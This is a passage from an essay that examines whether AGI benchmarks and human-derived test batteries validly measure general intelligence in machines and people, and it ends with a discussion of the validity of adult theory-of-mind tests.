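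The general factor may still be an ability. If children aged 5 to 15 took a battery of tests, the older ones would do better at almost everything, and a factor analysis would find a very large general factor that mostly reflected age. The older children really would be more able, but the result would tell us little about how children's abilities are organised. Size could play the same role in models, and Kearns assumes that it affects scores through ability. So the studies give some reason to think that models differ in overall ability, but not that this ability has the same parts as a person's.

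### Separate tests for machines

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They would base these tests on the ways models actually differ, which might include traits with no human equivalent, and leave out human traits that prove meaningless in machines.

Invariance can fail between two models, so the new tests would have to solve this problem even if they weren't used to compare models with people. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. If extra legal training raised a model's accuracy in law by 20 percentage points, the model would gain about 353 correct answers. It could then get every chemistry question wrong and still have a higher total than before. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to call that an increase in general intelligence.

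Researchers don't agree on whether a model is more like one person or a population, since it can answer the same question in many different ways. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since thousands of them are variants of a few originals and developers replace them within months. Even in people, establishing that a trait exists can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and they were still gathering evidence for the distinction in 1999.

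On the other hand, AI researchers can run experiments that psychologists can't. They can give a model the same question again with the answers reordered, without the risk that it remembers the first attempt. They can also give several models the same practice material before a test, so that differences in familiarity no longer distort the comparison.

It is easy to mistake a well-run test for a valid one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the 2025 definition its top rating for operationalisability, which is whether competent people could agree on the outcome of the test. But it treats this as evidence of reproducible procedure only. Two examiners could follow the same instructions and get the same score for a model without knowing whether the items measure the same property in a machine as in a person. It also leaves open whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable.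 (The ratings are one author's judgements, and nobody else has yet tested them.)

Invariance checks seem to me well justified in principle but hard to pass in practice. Separate tests built around machine-specific traits wouldn't fully replace the human ones, because they could show how models differ from each other but not how any model compares with a well-educated adult, which is what both AGI proposals are meant to measure.

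### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which puts narrow AI at the bottom of a scale, human-level AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. Because there are a great many goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and very badly with others, they think any single score requires arbitrary choices about which to include and how much weight to give each.

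In the earlier workplace example, the choice of formula determined whether the lopsided or the balanced system came out ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that for every formula that ranks two systems one way, another equally plausible formula will give a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also find the human standard hard to justify. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why the standard should be humans rather than apes. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a dolphin's list of important abilities would probably include echolocation. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", a term that openly describes resemblance to us. AI is more likely to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance with mistakes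 that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

If this is right, one absurd mistake isn't good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes that people can't detect. Later experiments suggested that the classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers don't understand what they are classifying. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany a high IQ in people.

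The argument is strongest against the AGI Score, which adds everything into one number. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by reporting ten results separately, but each is still a position on a human scale, and the same problem can arise within a single faculty. A system at the 70th percentile for social cognition might be moderately good at all of it, or excellent at spotting lies and unable to tell when someone is joking.

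Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The factor studies create a difficulty for this argument, because abilities were strongly correlated among the language models tested. A single number may therefore reasonably summarize how one model compares with another, at least on the kinds of tests in those studies. The studies included no people, so they don't show that models and people belong on the same scale.

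Hendrycks and colleagues could also reply that they never claimed to measure intelligence in general. They want to know when a machine can match an educated human, which is a reasonable question, if a human-centered one. This reply holds if readers take the score as a measure of how closely a system resembles a certain kind of person. It doesn't justify treating a low-scoring system as unintelligent, or assuming that a system must score 100% before it becomes very powerful.

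### The values in a definition

Which abilities a benchmark should count depends partly on what people value. Researchers can use factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together, but not to decide whether theory of mind should make up 2% of the total or 20%. A nursing home and a chip manufacturer could agree on all the evidence and still want different weights.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the AGI debate persists because of such differences in definition. It considers the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. That claim could be true under a definition that counts performance on a chosen set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but the systems they tested failed because their definition requires the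 whole range of abilities. People using these two definitions could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

The choice matters because contracts, regulations and company valuations can depend on whether a system counts as AGI. A single number also tends to hide the judgements behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends recording who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result and who can change the rules. It doesn't assume that a definition is wrong just because its author has a stake in the outcome.

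I think the batteries can still be useful even though they reflect values. A driving test does too, because someone decided that stopping for pedestrians matters more than parking neatly, but it still gives useful information about drivers. People who disagree with its priorities can read the marking scheme and argue for a different one. They can do the same with both AGI proposals, which publish their marking schemes.

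### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet observed that developers can game human intelligence tests by solving the problems themselves and writing the solution into the program, much as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with a program for analogy problems. Such a program can get a high score without being able to do anything else. Chollet therefore proposed that AI tests ignore accumulated knowledge and measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

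Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. A test of their final performance would give them the same score, but on Chollet's view the fast learner is more intelligent. A fair comparison also has to account for what each system knew at the start. If the fast learner had already mastered fifty similar games, its quick progress would be much less impressive.

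This approach addresses the problem of the 12 familiar stories. It also doesn't rely on a list of human faculties, and a system can't pass just by storing more facts. But it still depends partly on the human scale. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force, so human ability still determines which puzzles are suitable. A fish that senses electric fields might instantly learn some patterns that would baffle a human, but the test doesn't include them.

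There are endless possible tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that any way of choosing between them, even one that makes no reference to people, is as arbitrary as any other way of weighting abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the narrower worry that the puzzles may measure a talent for abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and that people find them easy, so failure points to a real gap, but this answer again uses people as the standard.

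GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the set-up, which makes it hard to say how efficiently the model itself learns. ARC-AGI-2 was also harder than its predecessor, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Chollet's approach replaces the human list of abilities with a better-defined question, but people still have to set the tasks and decide what counts as fast.

### What scores can show without a shared construct

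Defenders of the batteries can concede much of this. A model's results on varied, unseen tasks could still help forecast what it will get right next, even if its "theory of mind" has little in common with a person's. Many users care more about that forecast than about whether the label is accurate.

Some evidence supports this view. The predictors that Zhou and colleagues built did fairly well on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on. Kearns held out each of his 19 tasks in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then worked out how those capabilities related to performance on the held-out task among the lower-scoring models, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, so the capability estimates carried useful information beyond the models' size.

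When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are valuable for ranking models, but say the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models learn from very different data, so a model that beats most people on one test may lose to them on a similar one.

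This restriction is a serious problem for AGI batteries, because they compare machines with people. It also means evaluators can't avoid the problem of invariance by saying they only care about performance. In the example with the 20 stories, the model gets about 15 right. A person with the same score would probably get about three-quarters of a new set right, but the model would get only half, because its advantage came from stories it had seen before. Evaluators could check for this by giving the model and people a second test with unfamiliar plots and a different format. If the model's score fell much further than the scores of people who did equally well on the first test, its original percentile would be a poor guide to how it would handle new social situations.

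## The case that the bar excludes people

Many people would fall short of the marks that the two AGI proposals set for machines. Critics take this as a sign that the marks are wrong. Their exclusion argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary adults have general intelligence, even though all of them are poor at some things.
2. If a criterion for general intelligence fails people who have general intelligence, the criterion is wrong.
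3. The AGI batteries require a test-taker to reach a set mark on every ability.
4. Many ordinary adults miss the mark on at least one ability.
5. So the batteries set the wrong criterion for general intelligence.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend the ideas behind the first two steps in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment for *Nature* by four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They treat people as clear examples of general intelligence, a pocket calculator as clearly lacking it, and any exact threshold between them as arbitrary. Daily Nous quotes the comment at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Johnson, who covered it for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do.

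This mistake is easy to make because "human-level" is ambiguous. Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". "A human" could mean a typical individual or anyone at all. If it means anyone at all, a machine would have to speak Basque, write good sonnets and prove theorems in topology, which hardly any one person can do.

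The argument supports two objections. The first is that the definition is wrong, because the bar doesn't separate what has general intelligence from what lacks it. The second applies even if researchers may define AGI however they like. People also fail to reach the bar, so a machine's failure to reach it doesn't show that the machine lacks general intelligence. Some replies answer only one of these objections.

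### Above the median on all ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on one or more of their ten faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people are probably below the median on at least one of the ten.

If the faculties were unrelated, the answer would be the chance of getting ten heads in a row, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher. A simple model gives an idea of how much higher. Suppose that scores on each faculty follow a bell curve, and that every pair of faculties has the same correlation, r. Each score is then the sum of a part that all ten faculties share and a part specific to that faculty:

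score = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × specific part

Both parts follow a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For someone whose shared part is z, the chance of reaching the median on any one faculty is Φ(z√(r/(1 − r))), where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. The specific parts are independent, so the chance of reaching all ten medians is that number to the power of ten. Averaging over everyone gives the share of people who do it:

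share = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z√(r/(1 − r)))¹⁰ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and the integral runs over all values of z.

| Correlation between faculties (r) | People at or above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

At r = 0.5, the chance of reaching the median on all ten tests is exactly 1 in 11. The shared and specific parts of each score have equal weight, so a score reaches the median whenever its specific part is at least as high as minus the shared part. Minus the shared part is a random draw from the same bell curve as the ten specific parts. A person therefore passes all ten tests if that draw is the lowest of the eleven, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest.

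Judging by Ilić and Gignac's figures, a correlation of 0.5 is fairly realistic for people. At that correlation, ten out of eleven adults would show "significant cognitive weaknesses" if evaluators described people as Burnell and colleagues describe systems.

The equal correlations are a simplifying assumption. In practice, some pairs of faculties will be more closely related than others, and a few may trade off, which would lower the share of people above every median. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* includes the psychologist Alison Gopnik's point that young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same changeable minds make them poor long-term planners. Her example compares children with adults, so it doesn't show that adults who learn well plan badly.

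In the same model, a system at the human median on every faculty equals or beats half the sample on each faculty taken separately. But if r = 0.5, it equals or beats only 1 person in 11 on all ten at once, and another 1 in 11 equal or beat it on all ten. The other 9 in 11, about 82% of people, are better than the system at some things and worse at others. Most of them could find a job they'd do better than the system, and another they'd do worse.

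Even a low bar would exclude many people. At r = 0.5, the bar would have to be at about the 14th percentile on each faculty for half of people to clear it on all ten. With the bar at the 5th percentile, a quarter of people would still miss it on at least one faculty. About 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, though a simple model isn't very reliable so far from the average.

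Burnell and colleagues are probably right that a system with a significant weakness will fail at some tasks that most people can do. But most people also fail at something that most others can do. Plenty of competent adults can't follow a map or remember a name for five minutes. If that's all a weakness means, it's normal for a person to have one.

### Scoring some hypothetical people

The 2025 definition is more demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve full marks on Raven's matrices for the 90th percentile and above, and AGI requires full marks on everything, so this test alone keeps about nine in ten people in the comparison population from scoring 100% overall. Another test requires a short video of somebody typing, which an adult could film with a phone but no unaided human could generate.

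People who would do extremely well on everything except one group of abilities may be more useful examples. A woman who earns every point except 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for card sorting would score 96%. A man with dense amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, would lose all 10 points for long-term memory storage and score at most 90%.

A deaf person who loses all 10 points for auditory processing and the 2 for auditory working memory can score at most 88%. But 3 of the auditory processing points are for the quality of the test-taker's voice, so someone who went deaf in middle age and still speaks fluently might keep those and reach 91%. Both people could also lose points for cross-modal working memory, where some tasks pair sounds with pictures.

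All of these people would score far above the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. But none would reach 100%, so they would fall short of the full requirements for AGI, as GPT-4 did with 27%.

The definition's treatment of deafness fits poorly with its own reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. Ears are also sensors, so it is hard to see why a person should lose twelve points for poor hearing and none for poor touch. Chen and his co-authors make a similar point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that a system may not need every kind of sensory input to behave intelligently. An evaluator could meet the objection by, for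 example, testing a deaf signer's language in sign and dropping the items about rhythm and pitch.

Amnesia is a harder case, because memory is clearly part of the mind. A man with dense amnesia is certainly impaired, but that doesn't mean he lacks general intelligence. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. A defender of the bar might answer that the man built up his wide range of abilities before he lost his memory, and that a mind that had never stored anything would never have become general. That seems right, but it makes memory important for acquiring general intelligence, not necessarily for having it.

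### Averages that punish gaps

The people above get high scores partly because the AGI Score is an ordinary average, so their strengths make up for what they lack. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this averaging. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning reasonable competence in every domain, and that a system with no long-term memory shouldn't get a high score just because it is good at mathematics.

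Fourati uses the same family of averages that Prunty and colleagues apply to jobs, where a lower p lets strengths compensate less for weaknesses. Because any choice of p is debatable, he calculates the score for every p from 1 down to −1 and averages the results, which he calls the area under the curve. At p = −1 the score is the harmonic mean, which is stricter than the geometric mean. A single zero would reduce the stricter averages to zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth.

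By this method GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He gives GPT-5 one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do.) The same formulas give the following results for the hypothetical people:

| Test-taker | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only theory of mind, planning and card sorting | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Dense amnesia | 90% | 25% | 38% |
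| Deaf, no points for voice | 88% | 25% | 37% |
| Deaf, full points for voice | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-5, as scored by Fourati | 58% | 16% | 24% |

The man with amnesia drops from 90% to 25%, which puts him much closer to GPT-5 than to the woman in the first row. The two deaf people differ by only three points on the ordinary average but by more than sixty on the geometric mean, because only one of them has a zero for auditory processing.

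The 25% depends on the number that replaces the zero. If Fourati had used a thousandth instead of a millionth, the man with amnesia would have a geometric mean of 50%, and with a hundredth it would be 63%. With no replacement, it would be zero. The stricter averages detect a gap, but the size of the penalty is largely arbitrary when a domain score is zero.

They can also miss gaps. The woman in the first row loses only a few points overall, because theory of mind, planning and card sorting make up only 40% of the reasoning domain, and that domain, where she scores 60%, is one of ten. In an appendix, Fourati also takes weighted geometric means of the narrower abilities within each domain. If evaluators did that here and then took the geometric mean of the ten domains, her score would fall from 95% to about 58% on the same test results. Whether her problems with social and executive tests look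 trivial or serious therefore depends on where in the calculation the evaluator applies the penalty.

Fourati offers some evidence that his measure is more realistic than the ordinary average. GPT-5 scores 24% on his measure and 58% on the ordinary average, and the 24% is closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-4 scores 7% on his measure, close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. But this evidence covers only two models, and there is no particular reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of human ability.

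Fourati's strongest argument is that, in people, extreme imbalance between abilities tends to go with impairment in daily life. A low score may therefore be a useful warning that a person or system will struggle with tasks that combine several abilities. He says that low scores indicate fragility in such tasks and don't imply an absence of generalisation. But he also writes that an AI that fails completely in long-term memory or perception can't count as general. If that rule applied to all intelligence, it would apply to the man with amnesia too, and the exclusion argument would be a good reason to reject it.

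### Profiles and pass marks

Burnell and colleagues could reply that they propose a profile and never set a pass mark. The profile just describes a person at the 30th percentile for attention and the 80th for reasoning, as a doctor's chart describes someone who is short and has good eyesight.

This is a good defence of the profile, but it doesn't cover the researchers' further claim that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means "scores below the median", ten out of eleven people can't match that generality either. If it means something much worse, such as scoring below nearly everyone, the claim is more plausible, but the 5th-percentile example shows that it would still apply to a sizeable minority of people. The researchers could avoid the problem by saying only that the system is weak at that faculty,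 and judging its generality on other evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues can't make much use of this reply, because they do have a pass mark, and it's 100%.

### A target for machines

They have a better reply, which is that their definition applies only to AI, so a person who scores 90% isn't a failed AGI. Engineers often set targets that living things wouldn't meet. Regulators may require a passenger plane to keep flying after one engine fails, but that requirement doesn't imply that a bird with an injured wing isn't a flying animal.

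People also have reason to want a demanding target, because much of the interest in AGI comes from its possible effects on science and the economy. A machine with the abilities of a randomly chosen adult would be a remarkable achievement, but it might not change physics much, because very few adults make major contributions to the field.

*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and his co-authors for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they meant the same thing. The philosopher Daniel Story raises a related problem in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and his co-authors define their subject by what humans can do, but they call the claim that AGI needs a body biased towards humans. Story thinks an alien without a body might well be intelligent, but it wouldn't have AGI as they first described it, because it couldn't do some things people do, such as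 control movement. If he is right, a mind can be generally intelligent without meeting a given definition of AGI, even if that definition is correct.

This reply answers the objection to the definition, because Premise 2 concerns criteria for general intelligence and a target for machines isn't one. But if AGI is only the name of a target, missing it doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A developer who reports that a model scored 90% can't conclude from this that the model isn't generally intelligent, because the man with amnesia scored 90% too. Hendrycks and colleagues make this easier to forget by presenting their battery as a breakdown of general intelligence itself.

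### What people can do together

Another possible reply is that the right standard is humanity as a whole rather than an individual. People divide up work, as when an orchestra plays a symphony that no violinist could play alone. If AGI means a system that can do what people can do collectively, no individual should be expected to pass, so the fact that nobody does is not an objection to the standard.

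Burnell and colleagues go some way in this direction when they say that a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have would be a historic milestone. They also consider requiring a system to match the highest score in the human sample on every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends heavily on how many people take the test, so an evaluator could make AGI harder to reach just by recruiting more volunteers. On an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best score will be around 138 in a random sample of 100 people, 149 in a sample of 1,000, and 158 in a sample of 10,000.

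A group standard defeats both forms of the exclusion argument if its supporters are open about using one. They would have to say which humans they mean when they call the bar "human-level", and stop treating a machine that misses it as less general than a person. They would also have to explain why a single system should do alone what people do in groups, or allow a collection of specialised systems to pass together. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that it is open to debate which humans set the standard, and whether the exclusion argument succeeds depends on the answer.

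Hendrycks and colleagues can't defend the bar as an aggregate of what all well-educated people know and can do, because they explicitly reject that standard as superhuman. They say they want to capture abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. Each ability on their list may fit that description, but it can still be rare to have all of them. If 80% of people had each of ten unrelated abilities, only about 11% would have all ten.

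### What else is known about the test-taker

A low score may also be weaker evidence about a person than about a machine, because we know so much else about people. If a colleague does badly on a card-sorting test, we still have years of evidence that she can run a household, learn a new job and explain a joke. A new model may have no such record.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends this kind of unequal treatment in his comment on Daily Nous. Chen and his co-authors think that people should judge machines as they judge each other, by behaviour. Maudlin replies that knowing a human produced the behaviour is itself evidence. A glance is enough to recognise an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. He also imagines a vast lookup table that stores a suitable answer to every possible question, and so would converse perfectly well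 but have no intelligence.

Maudlin explains why good answers are weaker evidence when they come from a machine. The same reasoning applies to bad answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of test-takers with general intelligence fail a very easy test, along with 80% of those without it. Before the test, an evaluator gives a new machine a 50% chance of having general intelligence and a given adult a 99.9% chance. If both fail, the evaluator should lower the machine's chance to about 1% and the adult's to about 93%. The adult's failure calls for an explanation, such as poor eyesight or a misunderstood instruction, but she still very likely has general intelligence.

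This reply works well for easy tests that almost everyone passes. It doesn't rescue the demanding ones. Suppose instead that the test is to reach the median on all ten faculties, that ten out of eleven generally intelligent test-takers miss it, and that everyone without general intelligence misses it too. When the machine fails, the evaluator should lower its chances from 50% to about 48%. So the failure says almost nothing about a machine either. (Both examples also assume that a generally intelligent machine would fail as often as a generally intelligent person, which is the kind of invariance that the evaluator can't take for granted.)

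It doesn't support using the batteries to define general intelligence, either. Anyone who says the colleague is generally intelligent despite her score must be relying on some other idea of general intelligence, which makes the battery evidence of general intelligence rather than a definition of it. The conclusions that anyone, including a clinician or a court, can draw about her from her score depend on what the individual tests measure.

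### Do today's models already qualify?

Chen and his co-authors go further and conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is roughly what the Turing test requires, which is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest level is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best models already reach the expert level.

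Almost no individual human reaches that level, but their argument is still consistent because they treat expert performance as evidence that a system is intelligent, not as a requirement. They also point out that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, such as an ordinary conversation.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses good test results with intelligence. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, and the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. The Turing test is also easy to game. In one recent version, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but earlier, much weaker chatbots also fooled people with superficial tricks.

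They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could do this with new photographs too, but few would say they had an abstract idea of a person. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

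Finally, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accuse Chen's group of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their view, the models of early 2026 fell short because they lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning, and relied on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. This criticism is about particular models, so it might not hold for newer ones. Even for the models of early 2026, relying on people isn't decisive, because most employees also rely on someone else to set their tasks and check their work.

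Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, objects more generally that human minds and language models aren't directly comparable, and calls the symmetry between them fictitious. If so, Chen's group can't move straight from "people make mistakes and are still intelligent" to the same conclusion about models. For example, they treat a model's false statements as similar to people's false memories, but the philosopher Elisa Freschi comments on Daily Nous that the two can be completely different. Different mistakes don't prove a lack of intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, but they do make it harder to excuse a model's mistakes by pointing to people's.

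These objections weaken the claim that AGI has arrived much more than they weaken the exclusion argument, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't address. Their standard fits that argument quite well. A woman who does badly at card sorting may still find another way to work when her bus route closes, and keep her children fed during a power cut. Such flexible competence is common among people with low scores, so the standard doesn't exclude them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do presume that a generally intelligent system would do well on benchmarks, and the people in this section are a problem for that presumption if "well" means a high mark on everything. The problem affects Gary Marcus twice, since he co-authored both their paper and the 2025 definition.

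The exclusion argument only removes a reason for denying that models are generally intelligent; it doesn't show that they are. Someone who fails the parallel parking on a driving test may still be a good driver, but the failure isn't evidence that they can drive. To support their conclusion, Chen and his co-authors need direct evidence that models handle unfamiliar problems about as flexibly as ordinary people do, including people who would score badly on the batteries.

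## What tests of social understanding measure in people

The last section described a hypothetical woman who lost points for theory of mind, planning and card sorting. If the theory-of-mind tests don't measure how well she understands other people, her result is no reason to think she understands them badly. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies and found 75 different measures. The best known use false-belief stories, photographs of people's eyes, or stories about misleading and tactless remarks. All of them also draw on abilities that have little to do with understanding minds.

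### The false-belief story

In the classic false-belief test, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. The child then watches another puppet, Anne, move the marble to a box. The child passes by saying that Sally will look for it in the basket.

The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If the marble were still in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally. Yeung and colleagues trace the basic task to a 1983 study by Wimmer and Perner. Children usually master it at around age four, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024).

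A child also has to follow the story, remember who saw what, understand the question, and resist naming the place where the marble really is. Language seems to matter a great deal. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) cites one study in which comprehension of spoken language accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores, and another in which vocabulary accounted for nearly three-quarters. Deaf children, blind children, and children with fewer siblings or fewer adult relatives living nearby are also more likely to fail.

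The link with language is hard to interpret. A child may know what Sally thinks but misunderstand the question, in which case the test underestimates the child. But language may also help children learn about beliefs. Montgomery and colleagues cite evidence that preschoolers' grasp of sentences like "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" helps them to understand false beliefs. If so, some children with little language fail because they haven't yet learned that people can have false beliefs, and their scores are accurate.

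Nearly all adults pass the simpler tests, so psychologists add more layers of thoughts about other people's thoughts. In an adult version, the test-taker reads a story and then says whether one character thinks Sam is wrong to think that a third character wants to trick him. Questions like this partly test reading. When Montgomery and colleagues gave them to 207 American students, scores correlated with vocabulary at 0.25 but with working memory at only 0.08, which is surprising because the task involves keeping track of several people.

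### The Eyes test

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes test, is the most popular measure for adults, used in 149 of the 273 studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed. The test-taker sees 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and chooses which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Someone who guessed every time would get about 9 right. *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion* (Oakley, Brewer and colleagues, 2016) cites a comparison sample of 225 adults who averaged 27, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Researchers like the test partly because few adults get everything right, so it can distinguish between people who would all pass the story about Sally.

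Vocabulary is a large part of the difficulty. For one photograph, the correct answer is "pensive", and the alternatives are "irritated", "excited" and "hostile". Someone can recognise the look without knowing the word. Montgomery and colleagues gave the students they tested a definition of every word, and the scores still correlated with vocabulary at 0.25.

It is also unclear whether the 36 photographs measure one thing. If they do, people who do well on some of them should do well on the rest, which psychologists call internal consistency. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) cites a review of studies using the test, in which estimates of internal consistency ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 and 58% were below 0.70, a common minimum. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed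 nine datasets of between 558 and 9,267 people. Neither of the two factor models they took from theory fitted any of the datasets well, and they couldn't find a better model with several factors.

Some evidence supports the test. Lee, Nam and Hur (2020) validated a Korean version and found that a model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions fitted the answers of 200 Korean adults. *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy* (2016) cites a correlation of 0.65 between scores on repeated attempts, which it describes as fair. It also notes that the test distinguishes autistic from non-autistic adults. That difference is useful evidence that the test measures something real, though the groups might differ for reasons other than theory of mind.

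The answer key can also be a problem. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote the creators of a children's version, who used photographs from everyday settings and admit that nobody knows what the children in them were feeling. An answer scored as wrong on such an item is one the creators didn't expect, and it could still be true.

### Strange Stories and faux pas

In the Strange Stories task, which Happé introduced in 1994, someone says something that isn't literally true, and the examiner asks why they said it. A guest might tell the cook that a burnt pie is delicious. An answer earns full marks if it identifies what the speaker meant to do, such as spare the cook's feelings. The stories also cover lies, jokes, irony and misunderstandings.

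The faux pas test is similar. In one story, a woman shows a friend the curtains she just bought, and the friend says she doesn't like them. The test-taker has to notice that someone said something they shouldn't have, and explain why they shouldn't have said it, what they should have said instead, and what both people were thinking.

These tasks are closer to everyday social life than the marble-in-the-basket test, but they require more language. Test-takers have to understand a fairly complicated story and explain it aloud. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study in which vocabulary accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores. A man who says "he was being nice" may understand the guest as well as someone who explains the cook's feelings at length, but an examiner may not be able to tell.

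These tests also depend on social conventions. Whether a friend may criticise the curtains varies with the friend and the country. A test-taker who prefers frankness might say that nobody did anything wrong, even though she knows how both women feel. The Dewey Social Stories Test makes this dependence explicit, because examiners score each answer by how far it departs from the most common one. That is a reasonable way to measure how conventional someone's judgements are, but a person with unconventional judgements can still understand other people very well.

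### How far the tests agree

If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should also do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Warnell and Redcay (2019) checked for it in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* by giving preschoolers, school-aged children and adults a varied set of theory-of-mind tests. The tests barely correlated at any age. Among adults, correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

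Gernsbacher and Yergeau report a similar result for two of the most popular tests, Strange Stories and the Eyes test, which had an average correlation of 0.089 across 27 samples. At that correlation, people at the 10th percentile on the Eyes test would on average be at about the 45th percentile on Strange Stories. Human intelligence tests correlate much more strongly, typically at 0.45 to 0.50 according to Ilić and Gignac, even though they are supposed to measure different abilities.

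Some of the disagreement comes from poor reliability. If researchers know how reliable each test is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the measurement error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Montgomery and colleagues report the figures needed to do this for their students. Besides the tests described above, they used the Frith-Happé animations, in which a large and a small triangle move around a screen. In one of them, the large triangle seems to be coaxing the small one out of a box. Test-takers describe what happened, and they score more if they attribute thoughts and feelings to the triangles. (Someone who says that a triangle moved to the left is correct but scores badly.)

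| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
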